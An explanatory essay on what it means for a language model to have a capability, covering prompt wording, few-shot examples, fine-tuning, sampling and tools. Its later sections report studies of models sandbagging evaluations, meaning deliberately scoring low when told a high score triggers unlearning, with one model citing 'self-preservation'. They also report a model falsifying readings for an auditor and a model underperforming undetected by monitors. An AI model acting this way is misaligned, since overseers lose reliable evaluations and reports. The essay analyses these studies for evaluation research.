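# What a language model is able to do: definitions based on prompting, examples, fine-tuning, sampling and tools

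## What it means to say that a language model can do a task

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. It answers questions by writing one piece of text at a time, and the strongest models now write software, solve research problems in mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. People who build, regulate or buy these models want to know what each one can do, and they mostly find out by testing it. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test. A model may fail a task when the tester asks plainly, then succeed when the tester rewords the question, adds a few solved examples, trains the model a little further, allows many attempts or supplies a calculator. Whether the model "can" do the task then depends on which of these changes count as fair.

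A model's capability, or ability, is what it can do, as opposed to what it does on one occasion. An intervention is anything an evaluator changes or adds to get better performance. Some interventions bring out a skill the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. Others teach the model, giving it a skill or an answer it did not have before. Most disputes about what a model can do are about whether an intervention was elicitation or teaching.

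### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text. Most common words get a token of their own, and rarer words break into several. The text that someone gives the model is the prompt. From the prompt the model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put at the order of ten thousand tokens. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

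P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The program around the model then samples one token, meaning that it draws the token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely token, and at temperature zero it always does. At ordinary settings the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

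The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine the scores. A model has between a few million and more than a trillion of them, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). They start out random. Pretraining then adjusts them, using up to trillions of tokens of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. It may take minutes or hours, whereas pretraining a large commercial model may take months.

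Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but without example answers to copy. The model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of the answer, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

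An evaluator can also get better answers without changing the model's weights. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples of the task before the real question. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, so that it computes each step from text that includes the earlier steps. In the 2022 experiment that made the technique popular, as van Duijn and colleagues recount it, a prompt with worked reasoning raised accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems from 16% to 47% with the same weights.

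### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a similar problem before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. A theory of grammar describes an ideal speaker who never gets distracted, runs out of memory or makes mistakes. Real speakers do all of these things, but someone who loses track of a long sentence halfway through still knows English.

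Cognitive scientists extended the distinction to other skills. *Aspects* was mostly concerned with knowledge that doesn't show in performance, but people can also perform well without the knowledge being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a knowledgeable student who fails an exam because of anxiety and a student who passes by cheating. The paper also criticizes researchers who study language models for asking whether a good score is genuine but seldom whether a bad one is.

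Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to models using the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a dark room, but nobody concludes that he has lost his skill. On their account, the wording of the prompt, the sampling procedure and even the way the text is split into tokens affect a model's performance as lighting affects Kevin's, so a model can fail under poor conditions and still have the capability.

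The analogy is helpful, but it assumes we know what normal conditions are. We know roughly what good light is because we know what eyes need, but nobody has an equally settled idea of the normal conditions for a language model. It is unclear, for example, whether letting a model write out its working is more like switching on the lamp or more like handing Kevin a catalogue of known forgeries. Chomsky could set memory limits aside because they have nothing to do with grammar, but it is much less obvious which of a model's limits have nothing to do with multiplication.

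*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) treats the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. This approach works well when a tester can compare two candidate sentences or completions, and it gives credit to base models that favor the right answer but cannot produce it in the required format. It is less useful for a task like repairing a large program, which has no short list of candidate answers to compare.

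Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the model's internal activity. But van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself, in which case the skill belongs to the probe. So probing also raises the question of whether training elicited an existing skill or taught a new one.

### What a definition has to fix

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) notes that the literature uses the word "capability" loosely, and proposes its own operational definition. A definition needs at least four things for two evaluators to apply it and get the same answer.

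The claim that a language model can do a task requires a defined task and a test of success. Both are easy to specify for adding two-digit numbers, since the tester can draw pairs of numbers and check the sums. They are harder to specify for detecting forgeries, where the choice of test items changes which ability is tested. If all the test vases come from the Yuan dynasty, the score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

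The next part of the definition is the permitted set, which is the interventions the definition allows, such as trying several prompt wordings, fine-tuning the model, or connecting it to other software. The permitted set also determines what the claim is about. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a new model, and they treat the surrounding software as background. van Duijn and colleagues point out that a skill missing from the bare model may appear in the larger system of model, tools and memory. Either way of drawing the line is reasonable if a claim uses it consistently.

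Each permitted intervention then needs a limit. "Fine-tuning allowed" could mean fifty examples or fifty million, and "several attempts" could mean three or ten thousand. People leave out these limits more often than any other part of the definition, but the limits matter as much as the list of permitted interventions.

Finally, whether a model can do a task depends on how often it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny probability of giving any answer a real model could give, but it would be wrong to say it can do every task. One success therefore proves little. One failure also proves little, because it can result from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or a mistake in reading off the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists these as ordinary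 causes of failure and defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. The success rate that matters depends on the purpose. For hate speech or something worse, an evaluator may care whether the model succeeds even once.

### Nothing allowed, everything allowed

Even if the permitted set is empty and the model is simply asked a plain question, someone has to choose the wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that choice matters on eight openly available models, using 500 problems from each of three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One language model reworded every problem, for instance by changing the tone or reordering the information. Another discarded any rewording that altered the correct answer, leaving about 20 versions per problem on average, and a third marked the answers. The models under test ran at temperature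 zero, so random sampling did not affect the results.

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original grade-school problems. It got 38.2% of them right under every wording and 99.2% right under at least one. The gap between these two percentages averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

The 74.7-point gap does not measure hidden skill, because a gap of this kind grows with the number of rewordings. If each of twenty wordings had an independent 5% chance of error, a model would get all twenty right on only 36% of problems, which is close to Phi-4's worst case. Someone guessing blindly among four options would be right at least once in twenty tries more than 99% of the time. Still, the errors are not pure noise, since the models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording caused the most errors.

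Average scores change much less. Across 26 paraphrases of each prompt, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports median gains of little more than 1% even for the most helpful kinds of change. The two results are compatible because answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in an average. Some effects were also much larger than the median. One type of change raised a large model's summarization score by 23.6% and lowered a small model's by 16.4%.

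Newer models' scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models invent alien creatures and scores how unusual they are, compares its standard prompt with five rewordings. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model in that comparison, scored 5.16 on the standard prompt and higher on all five rewordings, from 5.27 to 7.97. If ability is defined by performance on a single fixed prompt, then, a model's ability can change with each wording.

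A definition that allows every method is worse. Every language model began as a network with random weights, so if unlimited training is allowed, that random network could already do whatever the trained model does. A claim about what a model can do would then no longer be about that model in particular. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. Because the difference is one of degree, a definition cannot allow fine-tuning and exclude training without specifying how much training is allowed.

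If any amount and any kind of training is allowed, it is also nearly impossible to establish that a model cannot do a task, because a failed attempt shows only that nobody has found the right training method yet. For example, large models have failed to multiply two four-digit numbers even after fine-tuning on exactly that task. Yet a model reached perfect accuracy with a different training method, which *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzes. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), accuracy at multiplication rose from about zero to 100% during reinforcement learning. Some limits would remain, since a tiny network cannot store much information and some tasks have no data to learn from, but these are limits on architectures and datasets.

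Working definitions therefore fall somewhere in between. For example, the definition OpenAI researchers published in 2021 with Codex, a code-writing model, allows prompting, as well as fine-tuning on much less data than was used in pretraining. Other definitions differ on whether to report a model's best performance or its performance in typical use.

### One model, five scores

In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model to multiply random pairs of three-digit numbers and counts only exact answers as correct. None of the test problems appeared in the training data or as examples in the prompts.

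| Condition (invented) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 12% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 55% |
| Written reasoning before the answer | 90% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 solved examples | 97% |
| Access to a calculator | 100% |

Can this model multiply three-digit numbers?

A blind guess would almost never be right, because the answers range from 10,000 to 998,001, so even a score of 12% is not luck. But the model might still be unable to multiply three-digit numbers in general. In 19% of these problems at least one number ends in zero, and those problems are much easier. A model that got about five in eight of them right, and none of the rest, would score 12%.

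With five examples, the score rises to 55%. There are 810,000 possible ordered pairs, so the five examples cannot have supplied the other answers. They may have shown the model, which had been giving round figures, that the evaluator wanted exact ones, or they may have conveyed something about the method. The evaluator would have to read the wrong answers to find out. The score then rises to 90% when the model writes out its reasoning, with no change to its weights. We would normally say that a child who needs pencil and paper can do long multiplication, unless the task is mental arithmetic.

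Strictly, the 97% is the score of the fine-tuned model, whose weights differ from the original's. The 200 training examples cover about 0.025% of the possible problems, so the model did not reach that score by memorizing answers. Harding and Sharadin would take success after so little training as indirect evidence that the original model had the skill. Someone else could reply that 200 examples are enough to teach multiplication to a model that could almost do it already. When the model uses a calculator, the calculator does the multiplying, and the model only has to recognize a multiplication problem and copy two numbers correctly. That is still a real skill, and it may be the only one that matters to a customer.

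The required success rate matters as much as the interventions allowed. The five examples are enough for a 50% success rate, but 95% requires either fine-tuning or the calculator, and only the calculator reaches 99%.

This example is out of date. By mid-2026 most models could solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Frontier models still couldn't solve five-digit multiplications unless they wrote out their working, so the same puzzle now arises with five-digit numbers.

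None of this settles whether the invented model can multiply, but the answer affects how an evaluator explains its failures. When asked plainly, the model gets 88 out of 100 problems wrong. An evaluator who takes the 12% as its ability can explain these failures by saying the model could not do better, while one who takes the 90% needs another explanation for most of them.

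## How a definition of ability turns a failure into inability or unwillingness

If a model fails at something it can do, the failure needs an explanation other than inability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) offers one, which is misalignment. This means roughly that the model isn't doing what its user wants even though it could. The paper introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI had trained to write Python programs, and an appendix gives conditions under which a bad output counts as misalignment. Those conditions depend on a definition of ability, so any weakness in the definition also weakens the judgment of whether a model is misaligned.

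### The definition in the Codex paper

Researchers at the time informally called a model aligned with a user if it intended to do what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear whether a program that predicts text intends anything, so they looked for conditions a tester could check by experiment.

On their account, a model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity to perform X, even a latent one. A tester can establish this by getting the model to perform X. To do so, the tester may reword the prompt, fine-tune the model on far less data than pretraining used, perform "model surgery" (directly altering the inside of the model), or use another technique that draws on latent skills without adding new ones. The tester can also find another task, Y, that the model is capable of and could not solve without doing X. For example, a model that does long division by the school method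 must be able to subtract.

On this account, a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Suppose somebody asks for a formal letter and gets a chatty one. The chatty letter is misalignment if the model writes good formal letters when the prompt is slightly different and can tell which requests call for one. If nobody can get the model to write a formal letter, the chatty one looks like inability.

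Chen and colleagues give sufficient conditions for ability but not necessary ones, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. As testers find better prompts, failures that once looked like inability come to count as misalignment, and the definition has no condition that would reverse the change.

The invented model from the previous section got 12% of three-digit multiplications right when asked plainly and 90% right when it wrote out its reasoning. So of the 88 problems in every 100 that it got wrong when asked plainly, it could have solved at least 78 by writing out its reasoning. All 78 count as misalignment if the user wanted exact answers, the model was free to write out its reasoning, and it could infer what the user wanted. This can seem harsh, but some of the harshness is deliberate. Chen and colleagues were looking for problems that won't go away, and may even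 get worse, as models become more capable, and a model's failure to use the skills it has is a good candidate.

The definition also covers refusals. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison meets every condition, since the user wanted the explanation and the model could have given it. The definition measures only alignment with the user, though the developer may have wanted the model to refuse.

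### The experiment with buggy examples

Chen and colleagues applied the definition to Codex using HumanEval, a set of programming problems they wrote by hand. Each problem has a short description, a reference solution and automatic tests. For 30 problems they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early or a one-character typo. Code like this often runs without an error message but gives the wrong result.

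They then put three solved examples, drawn from those 30 problems, before each test problem. In one version all three solutions were correct, in another all three had bugs, and another had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The models attempted 158 problems at a low temperature (0.2), and no problem appeared among its own examples.

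The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the models to write correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even with no examples, they did significantly worse than after correct ones.

Chen and colleagues concluded from this that Codex was misaligned. The scores after correct examples showed that the models could write code with fewer bugs, and the instruction made it clear what the user wanted. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models could tell a request for correct code from a request for buggy code. They assumed that a little fine-tuning would easily teach a model to detect the instruction. That's plausible, but the definition also requires the ability to tell these requests apart, so the conclusion rests partly on an assumption.

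"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" attributes the result to Codex having learned to continue code as its training data would, where buggy code tends to come with more buggy code. A larger model is a better predictor, so it should also be better at matching the quality of the code before it. The growing gap fits this explanation, but the gap could also grow because larger models solve more problems to begin with. In the paper's main tests, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems in one try, and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made each model fail a fifth of the problems it would otherwise solve, the gap would grow from 2.6 points to 5.8 points, even though the examples had the same proportional effect on both models.

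Chen and colleagues worried most about another explanation, that the buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that they disrupted the models' performance. In that case the models would be unable to write good code after such a prompt, and the result would be a robustness failure, meaning that a skill breaks down on unfamiliar input. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub, the source of the training code, contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common bugs.

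That reply is fair, but the definition is still ambiguous. "Capable of outputting A" could mean capable after some prompt or capable after this particular prompt. On the looser reading, almost any robustness failure counts as misalignment, because a model that fails on an odd prompt will usually do better on a normal one. On the stricter reading, a tester has to get good code out of the model with the buggy examples still in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tried only one way to do this, adding an instruction, and it helped only a little. They could also have fine-tuned the models on a few prompts in which correct code follows buggy code. If a small amount of this training closed the gap, the models would have counted as capable on the stricter reading too.

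### A clause that assumes the answer

A larger problem is that the definition of ability is circular. It admits only a technique which "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", but we wanted a definition of ability to settle whether a technique brings out a skill or adds one. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 5,000 chess games and it then plays legal chess. By this definition, the model was capable of chess before the training if the training brought out a latent skill. But to know whether it did, we would have to know whether the model could already play chess.

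The restriction could be read as applying only to the last item on the list, the unnamed "other technique". Prompting and small amounts of fine-tuning would then count automatically, so the definition would no longer be circular, but it would also lose most of its restriction. A model would count as able to give an answer even if the prompt contained that answer. And "much less data than pretraining" could still be an enormous amount, because pretraining uses so much.

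Codex is a good example. OpenAI made it by training GPT models on 100 billion tokens, mostly code, which raised the share of HumanEval problems that the 12-billion-parameter model solved in one try from 0% to 28.8%. Few people would say that the original model could solve them all along, but the definition gives no number that rules this out. A comparison that Chen and colleagues made for other reasons more or less does. Models that started from GPT's weights learned faster than models trained from scratch but ended up no better, so the skill came mainly from the new data. Further training on correctly written standalone functions raised the score from 28.8% to 37.7%, and it is much harder to say whether that gain was a new ability.

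Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition "has various problems and subtleties". The circularity matters little for their own experiment, because three correct solutions to unrelated problems can't teach a model to program. The model must already have had the skill, however "latent" is defined. The circularity becomes a problem when a few hundred or a few thousand training examples produce a large improvement.

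One solution is to drop the word "latent" and list the permitted kinds of help and their limits. The verdict then becomes "the model would have succeeded with this much help", which two evaluators can check, although it no longer shows whether the help taught the model anything. For prompts, a rule of thumb is to ask whether the change would help a person. Turning a question into an unfinished sentence for the model to complete teaches a person nothing new, so a better score suggests that the model already had the skill. A worked hint would help a person, so it might be teaching the model.

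That rule doesn't help with fine-tuning. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on three-digit addition and finds that it has become better at one-digit addition. If the training was too slight to teach anything, the original model had been doing worse than it could. But it's hard to define "too slight" without asking what the model could already do. The test can also mislead about the fine-tuned model, which may add single digits correctly inside a longer sum but get them wrong when someone asks for them directly. Strictly applied, the definition makes this model misaligned on one-digit sums, though the training may simply have narrowed it to one type of question.

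### Knowledge that a model uses but cannot state

The other way to show that a model can do X is to show that it can do a harder task Y. This avoids some of these difficulties, but the tester has to know that Y can't be done without doing X, which is hard to tell from a model's outputs alone. Someone who multiplies 37 by 24 on paper has to know that 7 times 4 is 28, but a model may use a different method.

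A tester checking whether a model knows a fact can usually establish only that the model did something from which the fact follows. For example, a model may write correct loops in an obscure programming language. The loops are correct only because they follow the language's rule for whether list numbering starts at zero or one. But the model may have learned the pattern of the loops as a whole and be unable to answer a direct question about the numbering.

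The second route to ability seems to add something only where prompting and fine-tuning both fail. One could argue that the model is close enough to knowing the rule, since it could work the rule out from its own loops with a little reasoning, and that anyone worried about what a model might do with its knowledge should treat it as knowing the rule. But if the step is that easy, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning should get the model to state the rule, so the first route already covers the case.

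A model may use knowledge that it can't be fine-tuned to state, much as most cyclists can't describe how they steer to keep a bicycle upright. The part of the model that works out X could affect its plans but not its answers to questions about X. Fine-tuning it to state X would then fail, and a tester would conclude that the model didn't know X even though it was still using it. Tests of behavior alone might detect the knowledge's effect on another task, but they would struggle to show that X was involved.

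A model may be able to use a fact that it can't state. This possibility is a reason to distrust findings of inability, but it isn't evidence of unwillingness, because such a model isn't withholding the fact when it fails to state it. A failure shows unwillingness only if the model was able to produce the output that the user asked for.

### From "could have" to "would not"

Even when an evaluator has shown that the model could have produced A, there are several ordinary explanations for why it produced B. One is that B may be better in other ways the user cares about. A user prefers working code, other things being equal, but may also want code that is short and easy to read, and might accept slightly buggier code that is much clearer. Strictly, then, the evaluator has to show that the model could have done better overall, not just on the quality the test scores. This makes little difference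 in the Codex experiment, since a bug in a ten-line function isn't offset by any other benefit, but it matters more for essays or advice.

The model may also have misunderstood the request. Testers can check this, but they need more than one or two prompts, because a model that guesses what the user wants will sometimes guess right, and an evaluator could pick out those cases as proof that it understood. Even strong models often misunderstand. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report released with the model in 2026, describes tests by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that examines models for deceptive behavior. In about 70% of samples from one test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose. A model that gets a low score in that situation may have sincerely attempted the wrong task.

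A model may also fail because of competing instructions. *AI Sandbagging* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when prompted to, did badly on tests of dangerous skills while doing normally on harmless ones. ("Sandbagging" usually means deliberate underperformance on a test.) The result matters to anyone who relies on such tests, but a model that fails because its prompt tells it to, or because a developer trained it to hide a skill, is doing as it was told. Evidence about unwillingness therefore has to come from a model that nobody told or trained to fail.

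It is not always clear whether a model fails from its own motive or because of its prompt, since a prompt can give a reason to fail without asking for failure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (2025) mentions that the model occasionally underperformed on purpose "when given an explicit in-context goal". In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025), Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on a test to avoid losing skills that it needed for a long-term goal given in the prompt. In a different test, which checked whether the model would falsify readings for an auditor, GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 3.4% of runs when the prompt only stated a goal, and in 21% when the prompt added that nothing else mattered. So part of what looks like a model's own motive may be obedience to a strongly worded goal.

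The cause of a failure may also lie outside the model's choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable, published in June 2026, included a warning about people who used the model to develop other advanced language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, if a classifier detected such use, the system would silently degrade Fable's behavior. A tester who didn't know this might blame the model for a low score that the developer had caused.

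A tester can call a model "unwilling" if it fails when success has one consequence and succeeds when success has another, while everything else stays the same and nobody asks it to fail. This definition doesn't require the model to feel any reluctance, and an experiment can test for it.

### Low scores when a high score has a cost

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) uses a design close to this. Mistral Large receives a developer's note before a grade-school math problem. According to the note, a score above 5% on arithmetic will trigger unlearning, which is training that removes a skill. This version of the prompt gives the model no goal. The control group is told instead that the developers will not deploy the model if it does too poorly.

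*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used a similar arrangement with three models that had no special training to hide their skills. Each model had a simulated file system containing a document about the evaluation and a file of questions, and it opened the document in every trial. In the control condition, the document warned that a low score would trigger unlearning. In the next condition, a plain document warned that a score above 50% would trigger it.

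For the last condition, Chaudhary had another language model rewrite the warning for up to ten rounds. After each round, the rewriting model received the target model's score and tried to lower it. The resulting documents described irreversible damage to the model's "neural pathways" and included testimony from supposed earlier copies that had lost their skills. Chaudhary then ran 600 arithmetic questions and 164 programming problems, again from HumanEval, in each condition.

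| Model and task | Low score triggers unlearning | High score does (plain warning) | High score does (rewritten warning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, programming | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
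| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

The plain warning barely changed the models' scores, except for a drop of about four points in Llama's arithmetic. Scores collapsed only with the rewritten warnings. The plain warning gives the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because the two documents differ mainly in which score has the bad consequence, and by that comparison the models were hardly sandbagging.

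The collapse could reflect inability rather than unwillingness, because a long and frightening document could disrupt a model. This is the same robustness worry as in the Codex experiment. Chaudhary excluded a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a reason of this kind. It scored zero on two of the tasks, apparently because it had stopped producing valid answers. A control with an equally frightening document in which a low score brings the disaster would help distinguish the two explanations, but the control condition used an ordinary document.

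The arithmetic scores are still hard to explain by disruption alone. The questions were multiple choice, and a confused model that picked valid answers at random would get 25% right with four options and 10% with ten. GPT-4o-mini got 4%. To score that low, a model generally has to know the right answer and avoid it. This argument doesn't apply to Claude, whose 26.5% is about what guessing among four options would give.

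Competing instructions are the more serious difficulty. Chaudhary tried to rule them out by taking 2,419 wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama and replacing the model's written reasoning with its reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning showed signs of deliberate underperformance and the replacement restored the correct answer. This is good evidence that the written reasoning led to the wrong answers. But a model obeying the document as an order would give the same result, because its reasoning would also contain the decision to fail. In one example the model writes that it "must prioritize self-preservation", which fits following a rule at least as well as having a preference. The rewriting process also kept whatever text lowered the scores, and text that reads like an order to fail may lower them effectively.

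A model's stated intentions aren't a reliable guide either. In that same example, the model writes that it will choose the wrong answer and then submits the right one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini did this in 78% of the cases it had got right in the control condition. Counting statements of intent would therefore show far more sandbagging there than counting wrong answers.

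All three models date from 2024, and tests on newer ones have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo Research found evidence that an early version of that model underperformed on purpose when clues in the prompt suggested that a high score would lead to unlearning. Anthropic's own small review of the model's behavior on its real capability tests, which contained no such clues, found no signs of deception.

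In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models not to sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. It scored 100% on two of them with and without a reason to fail, and 99.6% on another that rewarded scores below 50%. But on that last test, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that someone was testing its alignment in 52% of samples with the incentive and 0% without it. In some of the samples with the incentive, it called the test a sandbagging evaluation. GPT-5.5 seems to have recognized the test from the incentive, so we can't infer from its score how it would behave if it believed the threat. GPT-5.6 also kept its accuracy when Apollo gave it a reason to answer wrongly.

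With the newest models, it is harder to tell from a model's reasoning whether it failed a task because it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on tests without the company's monitors noticing. These were adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they show that it can sandbag covertly, not that it does so unprompted. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sabotaging safety-related tasks that it doesn't like. To support that suspicion, someone would need to show that Astra scores lower on tasks with an obvious safety purpose than on matched tasks of equal difficulty without one.

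## Ability at best, in typical use, and when the model tries

A tester who says a model is holding back is comparing what it did with what it can do. "Can do" has at least three common meanings, and a model may pass under one and fail under another. Let s(c, x) be the probability that the model succeeds on test item x under condition c, where a condition includes the prompt wording, the sampling settings and anything else around the model that could vary. Let P be the set of permitted conditions and O the set of conditions that occur in ordinary use.

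Best-case ability = max over c in P of [average over x of s(c, x)]

Typical-case ability = average over c in O and over x of s(c, x), with common conditions counting for more

Guaranteed ability = min over c in O of [average over x of s(c, x)]

Suppose a company uses a model to sort complaints by department. The model gets 95% right when customers write full sentences, 80% when they write short notes and 50% when they send angry messages full of typos. If these are the only styles permitted and they make up 10%, 60% and 30% of the complaints, the model's best-case ability is 95%, its typical-case ability is 72.5% and its guaranteed ability is 50%.

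### What each definition is for

Safety evaluators mostly need to know what a model can do at its best, because someone who wants instructions for a poison needs only one prompt that works and will try many. The highest score evaluators find is only a lower bound on the model's true best, since a prompt nobody tried might do better. It is an upper bound on the danger only if the evaluators searched at least as hard as the people who would misuse the model.

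A company deciding whether to buy a model needs to forecast its typical performance, so the test has to resemble the work the model will do. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that will mostly judge reviews of romantic comedies, and should therefore be tested on plenty of them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items, which is also close to a typical-case definition.

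Someone who lets a model calculate drug doses wants a guarantee about how well it will perform. Testing can disprove such a guarantee but can't prove it, because an ordinary wording that nobody tested could still produce a worse result.

In the rewording experiment by Thakur and colleagues, the best and worst cases are more extreme than in these formulas. They take the best and worst wording separately for each problem, so no single prompt has to achieve either score. Their results still show roughly where an ordinary score falls in the range. Of their 24 combinations of model and benchmark, twelve had scores above 60% on the original wording, and in all twelve, rewording lost the model more problems than it gained. By contrast, Mistral-7B, a weak model, got 9.0% of a set of hard math problems right as originally worded and 46.6% right under at least one wording.

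This is partly because a model that scores 93% has little room to rise. Even so, a strong model's plain score is usually near its best case and is a poor guide to its worst.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text, and splits each task into steps that depend on earlier ones. It measures how often a model succeeds at a step with no help ("natural capability"), with correct answers to the earlier steps ("intrinsic capability") and with false ones ("resilience capability"). For example, a model that misreads the axis of a chart might still compare two bars correctly once the prompt supplies the axis values. Because the three conditions are defined exactly, the method needs no search over prompts, but it only works for tasks that divide cleanly into steps.

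### Why a high success rate may not be enough

All three definitions depend only on how often the model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that is a mistake, and they start from three requirements for any account of ability. More reliable success should be stronger evidence of ability. An ability should stay the same when only the way it is brought out changes, as Kevin's ability to recognize Ming vases stays the same when someone dims the lights. Accidental success should not count.

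They call the usual view the "orthodox" analysis, and suspect that most machine learning researchers hold it. On this view, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds. This is the best-case definition with a pass mark added. It meets the first two requirements but can fail the third, as Kevin's case shows. Kevin might have memorized all the test vases and their labels. Or he might be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn. In both cases he would score highly under good conditions without being able to detect forgeries.

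BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score dropped on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

Philosophers who study the word "can" face the same problem with people. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once, but few of us would say that he can hit it. *Ability and Possibility* argues that many of the classical analysis's difficulties arise because it accepts accidental success as proof of ability. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, also finds exceptions to the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it.

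Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition about trying. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which the following reliably holds: if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the model succeeds. Roughly, in the notation above:

Conditional ability = max over c in P of P(success | the output is aimed at the task, c)

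They call this "trying" for convenience and don't claim that models have intentions. They only need one explanation of the output to predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances better than other explanations do.

### A test for trying

Under their behavioral test, an output counts as aimed at a task if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant.

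Suppose someone asks a model what 23 + 34 is, and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay at 57 when the tester rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the model will still answer 57 when 24 replaces 23, so it fails the first part of this test. If the prompt is instead an instruction to give a random number between 50 and 60, the model may answer 57 by luck, but it will probably give another number when the tester rewords the question, and so fail the second part. The tester can also check the rival explanation directly, for instance by changing the 57 in the instruction to 61 and seeing whether the model then answers 61.

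To measure an ability, an evaluator checks whether the model was trying in each output, discards the outputs where it wasn't, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If a model refuses 60 questions out of 100, attempts 40 and gets 38 of those right, its success rate when it tries is 95%. Harding and Sharadin add that the result becomes less reliable as the evaluator discards more outputs.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis also separates interventions that change how often a model tries a task from those that change how often it succeeds when it tries. On their view, solved examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while written reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, without reducing its success when it tries. The main attraction of the account is that this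 distinction is close to the one between unwillingness and inability.

The test itself is less convincing. Read strictly, it requires an answer to survive every irrelevant change. A strict tester using Thakur and colleagues' rewordings would discard 59% of Phi-4's correct answers to the grade-school problems as not really attempts at arithmetic. That can't be right, so the test has to let an answer fail under some irrelevant changes, but Harding and Sharadin don't say how many.

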